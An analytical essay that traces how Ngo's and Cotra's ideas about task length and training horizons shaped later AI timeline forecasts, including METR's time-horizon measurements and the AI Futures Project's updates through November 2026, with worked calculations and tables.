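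On Ngo's scale, developing an app takes a day and a simple job in Photoshop takes a minute. AI became good at app development first, the reverse of the order that task length would suggest. This is the most awkward result for his framework, especially because both predictions came from the same post.

Ngo's prediction that AI would do better than most peer reviewers is harder to assess, because reviewers often disagree about the same paper and there is no agreed way to tell who is right. The closest evidence is a November 2026 METR test, reported by Newsroom America, in which models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The test came a year after Ngo's deadline, so the result counts somewhat against his prediction, but it covers only one field, and scoring an argument is only part of reviewing a paper.

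Ngo's most disputed prediction was that AI would write more effective real-world plans than any human. He explained that he meant on average across a wide range of fields. For example, AI would write better business plans than any one person could, averaged across all the businesses that had hired the consultancy McKinsey. Settling this would take a very large experiment in which real companies followed the plans.

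He expected humans to remain better at robustly pursuing a plan over several days. This was clearly right at the end of 2025, when the best horizon was under five hours even in software. By November 2026 the best horizon was more than three working days, but at a 50% success rate, which few people would call robust. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter, AI could reliably do only about five to seven hours of software work.

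Ngo also thought that humans would still be better at scientific breakthroughs, including new theorems, although neural networks would have proved at least one. Both predictions were correct. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which pairs a language model with a program that checks its suggestions, found a new result about sets of points in 2023, but people were still far ahead in mathematics as a whole at the end of 2025. Kokotajlo had replied to Ngo in 2023 that AI would be able to do everything on Ngo's list of things humans would still do better by the end of 2027, except perhaps manual labour. His forecast came true for theorems more than a year early, when AI settled several conjectures during 2026 that had been open for decades.

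### The dates in the biological anchors report

Cotra's 2020 report gave later dates. Cotra recalled in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* that the report put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at about 15% and the median at about 2050, which were also roughly her own views at the time. In 2022 she lowered her estimates of the horizon and of the model's size, and moved to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. One commenter found it odd that these figures imply an added probability of 3.75 percentage points a year in the late 2030s but only one point a year in the 2040s.

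By early 2026 Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would take over all AI research and development by the end of that year, and thought it much more likely within three to five years. Since 2022 she has thought that this would soon lead to a tenfold rise in economic growth, which is a separate milestone.

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in 2026, tried to explain what had gone wrong with Cotra's forecast. It relied on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared the report's assumptions with Epoch AI's data. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective computation, which counts more efficient training methods as extra computing power, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She was fairly close on spending and on the price of computation. Most of the error came from her assumption that training methods would become 1.3 times as efficient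 each year, when they became about three times as efficient.

Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main source was an image recognition study, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She slowed this to a halving every two to three years because she expected progress on a transformative model to be harder than progress on a narrow benchmark. Alexander's explanation for the error is that researchers had already made the easy improvements in image recognition, while many remained at the frontier. The study's unchanged rate would still have been much too slow and would have removed only about a third of the error.

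Crox's corrected numbers give a median of 2030 when put into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of Cotra's model. That version also allows for AI speeding up AI research, and had already moved the median from 2053 to 2043 before the corrections. The 2030 median is also still a forecast. Alexander judged the report's median mostly against what forecasters believed in 2026, when the world economy was not yet growing ten times faster. The data do show that Cotra's model was too confident, since it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect. One reason, which Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had pointed out, is that the model treated the rates of progress as fixed numbers and didn't allow for errors in them.

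### Whether the horizon bands mattered

Alexander thought that Cotra's choice of horizon made little difference to her dates. He argued that the shortest and longest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the middle one would barely change the result. He added that the total distance to cover is twelve orders of magnitude, and the gaps between the horizon bands are small by comparison.

The first argument is right about Cotra's average. She gave similar weight to the short and long bands, so removing both leaves the middle roughly where it was. But that doesn't make the horizon unimportant. People who put all their weight on the short band got much earlier dates. The two debaters who did this arrived at 2041 and 2031, though they also changed some other inputs.

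A calculation shows that the argument about scale is wrong. Cotra's median for the long band is 10³⁸ FLOP, seven orders of magnitude above the short band's 10³¹, and seven is a large part of twelve. The table shows when effective computation would reach each median if it grew at a constant rate from the roughly 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

| Band | Increase needed over GPT-3 | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
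|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10⁸ | 2034 | 2028 |
| Medium | 3 × 10¹¹ | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long | 10¹⁵ | 2047 | 2035 |

(The dates in the slower column are earlier than Cotra's own because she did not expect spending to keep growing so fast.)

Correcting the growth rate brings the medium band's forecast forward by about ten years. Moving from the long band to the short one does so by about thirteen years at the slower rate and seven at the faster one, so the growth rate and the choice of band matter about equally. Alexander is right that an error in a growth rate compounds, but this takes time. Between 2020 and 2026 the error reached a factor of about 700, or less than three orders of magnitude. It would take nearly 15 years to reach the seven orders of magnitude between the short and long bands.

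Alexander also thought METR's results had ruled out the short band, because AI could already do tasks that take people much longer than seconds. He confused the length of a task with the effective horizon length of the training. Models that learn mostly from short examples and then work for hours would support the short band.

A better test is whether AI becomes transformative at the amount of computation the band predicts. With growth of 10.7-fold a year, effective computation in 2026 is about 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. This is just above the 10²⁹ FLOP that Kokotajlo suggested in 2023, but the short band's median, about 10³¹ FLOP, is nearly 70 times higher. AI had not transformed the economy by the end of 2026, so Kokotajlo's figure looks somewhat low. However, new models take time to have economic effects, and the estimate of effective computation could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If growth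 continues at the same rate, developers will reach 10³¹ FLOP in about 2028 and 10³⁶ FLOP, the figure Kokotajlo attributed to Cotra, in about 2033.

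## How the ideas entered later forecasts and evaluations

Cotra's estimates of training computation soon became inputs to other people's models. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, used them to estimate how long it would take to go from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. That time depends on how much more effective computation it takes to train AI for all the tasks than for 20% of them, which Davidson called the effective FLOP gap.

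Horizon length was one of his clues to the size of the gap. If training with a ten-second horizon is enough for a fifth of the work, but doing all of it requires a one-month horizon, the gap is more than five orders of magnitude. Other clues suggested smaller gaps, of about five orders of magnitude based on the differences between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and about two based on the relation between brain size and intelligence in people and animals. His best guess was four, and he thought anything from one to eight plausible.

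Cotra's formula uses a single average horizon for one transformative model, so a longer horizon means a later date. Davidson let the horizon differ between jobs, which partly offsets the delay because AI that can already do the short-horizon jobs speeds up research and attracts investment, bringing automation of the remaining jobs closer. When he raised the training requirement from 10³³ to 10³⁹ FLOP and widened the gap between partial and full automation from three to six orders of magnitude, his model's date for full automation moved from 2038 to 2050. The date in Cotra's model moves from 2043 to 2062 for the same change in the requirement, although her target, transformative AI, is somewhat easier to reach than full automation.

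A wide gap also means more warning. Davidson expected effective computation to grow by about half an order of magnitude a year without help from AI, so crossing a gap of five orders of magnitude would take ten years. Help from AI would make the crossing about 2.5 times faster, cutting it to four years. The success of models trained mostly on short examples has since weakened the horizon argument for a wide gap, though his other clues don't depend on that argument.

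### More copies from the same training budget

Lukas Finnveden, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, drew a different conclusion from horizon length in 2023. In *Before smart AI there will be many mediocre or specialized*, he pointed out that a developer with enough chips to train a model can use the same chips to run an enormous number of copies of it. A longer horizon increases that number because it raises the compute needed for training but not for running the finished model.

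Suppose a model has p parameters and needs kp FLOP to process one token. It trains on m data points per parameter, each H tokens long, and training on a token costs three times as much as just processing it. Then

Training FLOP = 3kmHp²

If training lasts N seconds, the chips perform 3kmHp²/N FLOP per second. Dividing by kp gives the number of tokens they can process per second once training is over:

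Tokens per second = 3mpH/N

With k = 1.5, m = 20 and H = 3, a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP can train a model with 1.9 × 10¹³ parameters, which needs 2.9 × 10¹³ FLOP per token. If the run lasts 10⁷ seconds, or about four months, the chips perform 10²² FLOP per second. The same chips can process about 346 million tokens per second, enough to run about 346 million copies of the model at one token per second each.

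If the horizon is a hundred times longer and the model stays the same size, training takes 10³¹ FLOP, and chips that can do this in four months can run 35 billion copies of the model. If training compute stays at 10²⁹ FLOP, the developer can only train a model with a tenth of the parameters, and the original chips can run 3.5 billion copies of it.

The number of copies is less impressive when each job is long. If each job is as long as a training example, the chips can complete three times as many jobs in four months as the model attempted during training. This ratio is the same for any horizon, because a longer horizon gives the developer more copies but also makes each job longer.

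Finnveden also estimated a rough minimum for how much AI the whole world could run. He assumed that one model was trained with a horizon of one token, using a quarter of the computing power of the world's AI chips in 2023 for a year. Those chips could then process about 23 million tokens per second, or run roughly 500,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each. He concluded that AI would do more AI research than people do before any single AI could think as well as a human researcher. The early contribution would come from a lot of mediocre thinking, or from systems excellent at only some tasks. On the latter, he referred readers to Davidson's model and Ngo's framework, so his post drew on both Cotra's idea and Ngo's.

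Finnveden hoped this would make early AI easier to supervise, since people could follow each small step. A later reviewer of the post objected that extra thinking time had made models such as o1 better at hard problems, which isn't the same as doing more mediocre work in parallel. Finnveden replied that a long chain of weak steps could still count as mediocre thinking. But he accepted that o3's training might have rewarded the results of long stretches of reasoning, which would mostly undermine his hope that developers would avoid such training because of its cost. The calculation about copies doesn't depend on that hope, but it assumes that more copies can make up for lower-quality work.

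Davidson built a similar trade-off into his model. He calculated that a developer able to train AGI could run about 10 trillion copies of it. A developer with a weaker model could therefore run it for much longer on each problem, or generate many answers and pick the best. He thought this could reduce the training computation needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, and including this effect made his best-guess date about five years earlier.

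### How METR came to rate tasks by human time

METR, formerly called ARC Evals, needed a measure of ability because AI developers had committed to safety measures that depend on what their models can do, including whether a model could carry out dangerous projects by itself. A score of 60% on a benchmark doesn't show whether a model could do this. The time a skilled person would need for the tasks a model can complete is at least easy to interpret.

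The 2025 paper combined 66 new tasks, none longer than 30 seconds, with tasks from two existing METR sets. RE-Bench, the 2024 source of the seven machine-learning research problems, fixed the time and measured the score. HCAST, a larger collection from which the paper took 97 software tasks, measured how long people took to reach a target score. To put both on one scale, Kwa and colleagues used time, as HCAST had, and assigned every RE-Bench problem a length of eight hours.

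The statistical method came from psychological testing. In item response theory, researchers use people's right and wrong answers to estimate both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each person. Kwa and colleagues kept the theory's curve relating difficulty to the chance of success, but replaced estimated difficulty with the time people took to complete each task. This let them express ability in hours instead of as an abstract score.

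SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to public software, also came with estimates of how long each repair would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to it, the time horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suggested that the estimates might be too short for the easier repairs, because contractors who didn't know the code would need longer.

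The paper's credit to Ngo shows that METR knew his work by 2025, but not that his post led METR to start timing people. Timing a person is an obvious way to measure the size of a job, and SWE-bench Verified's annotators did something similar for their own purposes. Cotra influenced the measurement even less, since the calculation doesn't use her effective horizon length. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she still calls human task time the most useful framework for making benchmark performance intuitive.

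### One month as the threshold

Ngo's influence is better documented in METR's choice of how far to extend the trend. Kwa and colleagues calculated when AI would reach a time horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. In a passage quoted by the AI Futures Project, they give two reasons for choosing one month. The first is Ngo's claim that a 1-month AGI would outdo people at writing large applications, founding startups and making new scientific discoveries. The second is that new employees need about a month of learning before they become useful, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to pick up the background knowledge that a job requires.

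Ngo's definition explains why a month is an interesting length, but it doesn't support the claim that a 1-month AGI would "necessarily" exceed people at all these things. The definition only requires it to beat people on most tasks, so it could lose on some of his examples. The argument about new employees doesn't depend on Ngo, but METR's tasks are a poor test of it because they are self-contained, while a new employee spends much of the first month learning from colleagues. A main author of the paper, writing for METR, made a similar point about long horizons in general. Most projects that take people months involve working with others, and none of METR's tasks at the time did. If an AI had a three-year horizon, it would be unclear whether it could do a person's job independently or only with the usual guidance from a manager.

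The exact threshold matters little as long as growth is steady. Going from one month to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 3.6 doublings, or about two years at the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months and about 13 months at the rate of late 2026. The METR author considered the paper's most important results to be the growth rate and the date when horizons would reach one month, then estimated at 2030, and cared much less about any model's exact horizon.

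### The horizon a superhuman coder needs

For its AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, the AI Futures Project started from METR's trend to forecast when an AI would code at least as well as the best people. The group says its notion of a horizon comes more directly from Ngo's than from Cotra's. It used Cotra's idea to explain that AI has a horizon because developers train it mostly on short tasks.

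To forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, the forecasters had to estimate what horizon it would have on METR's tasks. Nikola Jurkovic, a METR researcher who helped with the forecast, gave a median of about six working weeks, with an 80% chance that the horizon would be between 16 hours and two working years (4,000 hours). Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project was far less certain, and the upper end of his range was 1,200 years. His range extended so far because he doubted that METR's tasks resembled real work, and thought a model might need a horizon of centuries on them before it could handle real projects that take a few months.

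Jurkovic's and Lifland's forecasts were nevertheless close. Both considered 2027 the most likely year, and their medians were October 2027 and December 2028, respectively. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had a median of January 2032. At a steady seven months per doubling, going from six weeks to 1,200 years (at 2,000 working hours a year) would take almost eight years, so such a wide range would normally produce very late dates too. The forecasters avoided much of this delay by giving considerable weight to faster-than-exponential growth.

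Later evidence has partly supported Lifland's doubts. Naam calculated that, at an 80% success rate, the horizons in the original AI 2027 scenario were more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google had found for work inside their companies. That is nearly seven doublings, or about two years of progress at the recent rate. The AI Futures Project judged in August 2026 that events were moving 70 to 90% as fast as in AI 2027. Both assessments can be right, because progress can be close to the scenario's pace even if horizons on test tasks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work.

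### Growth that speeds up

The AI Futures Project expects growth in AI's time horizon to speed up, partly because each further doubling should require fewer new skills once AI has general ones such as planning. The group also offers a mathematical argument. If AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, its horizon will be infinite. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so the real trend must grow faster than exponentially and reach infinity in a finite time.

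A time horizon can become infinite by a finite date if the doublings keep getting shorter. If one takes 3.6 months and each takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 3.6/(1 − 0.9) = 36 months. A reader trained in physics objected that such a curve is "unphysical" and that an exponential is usually the better choice. The infinity argument does prove less than it seems to, because steady doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours would reach 80,000 hours, about the length of a forty-year career, in three and a half years. AI could therefore exceed anything one person has time to do even if the doublings never got shorter. The argument from general skills is stronger, but nobody has yet measured horizons long enough to test it.

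The assumption about growth matters more as the required horizon gets longer. This table starts from the 27-hour horizon measured in November 2026 and a first doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Horizon needed | Each doubling 10% quicker | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (167 hours) | 9 months | 9 months | 10 months |
| 3 years (6,000 hours) | 20 months | 28 months | 40 months |
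| 1,200 years (2.4 million hours) | 30 months | 59 months | 11 years |

METR could largely ignore the problem because its threshold was close, but the AI Futures Project could not. The METR author warned that the AI Futures Project's later model is highly sensitive to its "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", which determines how sharply the growth of horizons speeds up. Changing this setting can move the forecast date of the first Automated Coder between 2028 and 2050. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Forecasters have little data for choosing the setting, so a forecast that depends on it rests heavily on judgment.

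### From horizons back to computation

That later model, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presented in December, also reconnects horizons with computation. It uses the horizon trend to estimate how much effective computation it will take to train an Automated Coder. Cotra tried to estimate the same quantity from the brain, whereas the AI Futures Project extrapolates from measurements of what existing models can do. The new median for full coding automation was three to five years later than before, mainly because of improvements to the model.

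*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) links computation to time horizon more simply. In its model, the horizon depends on computation and algorithms, and better algorithms come from experiments that also use computation. The horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to that of computation. If computation grew half as fast, a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 7.2 months, and a one-month horizon would arrive around June 2028 instead of September 2027. The result assumes that AI can't speed up its own development by improving software alone, whereas the AI Futures Project expects that it will.

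Forecasts still relied heavily on time horizons in the spring of 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Among other changes, he lowered the horizon he thought it would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. If horizons doubled steadily every 3.6 months, that change alone would bring the forecast forward by about six months.

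By August the group was less confident in the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that relying on horizons had "huge weaknesses". It was unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagreed strongly about how much the growth in horizons would speed up. The group added two alternatives, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift (how much faster AI makes the companies' programmers). They preferred uplift and kept horizons as one of three weighted methods.

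Their simplest uplift calculation extrapolates the extra speed, meaning the uplift minus one. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working twice as fast with AI, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold uplift. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The end point is easier to estimate than a horizon, but the starting point is uncertain. METR had measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which it considered an underestimate, while Anthropic's employees reported about 4.

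All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker support than agreement among three independent forecasts would be, because each method sets the same quantity in the same model.

In the November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues used five simple methods, none of which extrapolates time horizons. They extended trends in AI's judgment about research, how much it speeds up workers, and how much of Anthropic's research it does, and they also used a small model by Davidson. These methods put the arrival of an AI good enough to replace the best human researchers between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

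Time horizons could still affect the group's main model, which kept its existing settings. But the forecasters now used only the simulations in which AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026, the figure they derived from METR's estimate for Anthropic. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, fewer than 4% of simulations had reached that speed. The simulations they kept gave a median of February 2027, so this result depends much more on METR's estimate of the pace of research than on its time horizons.
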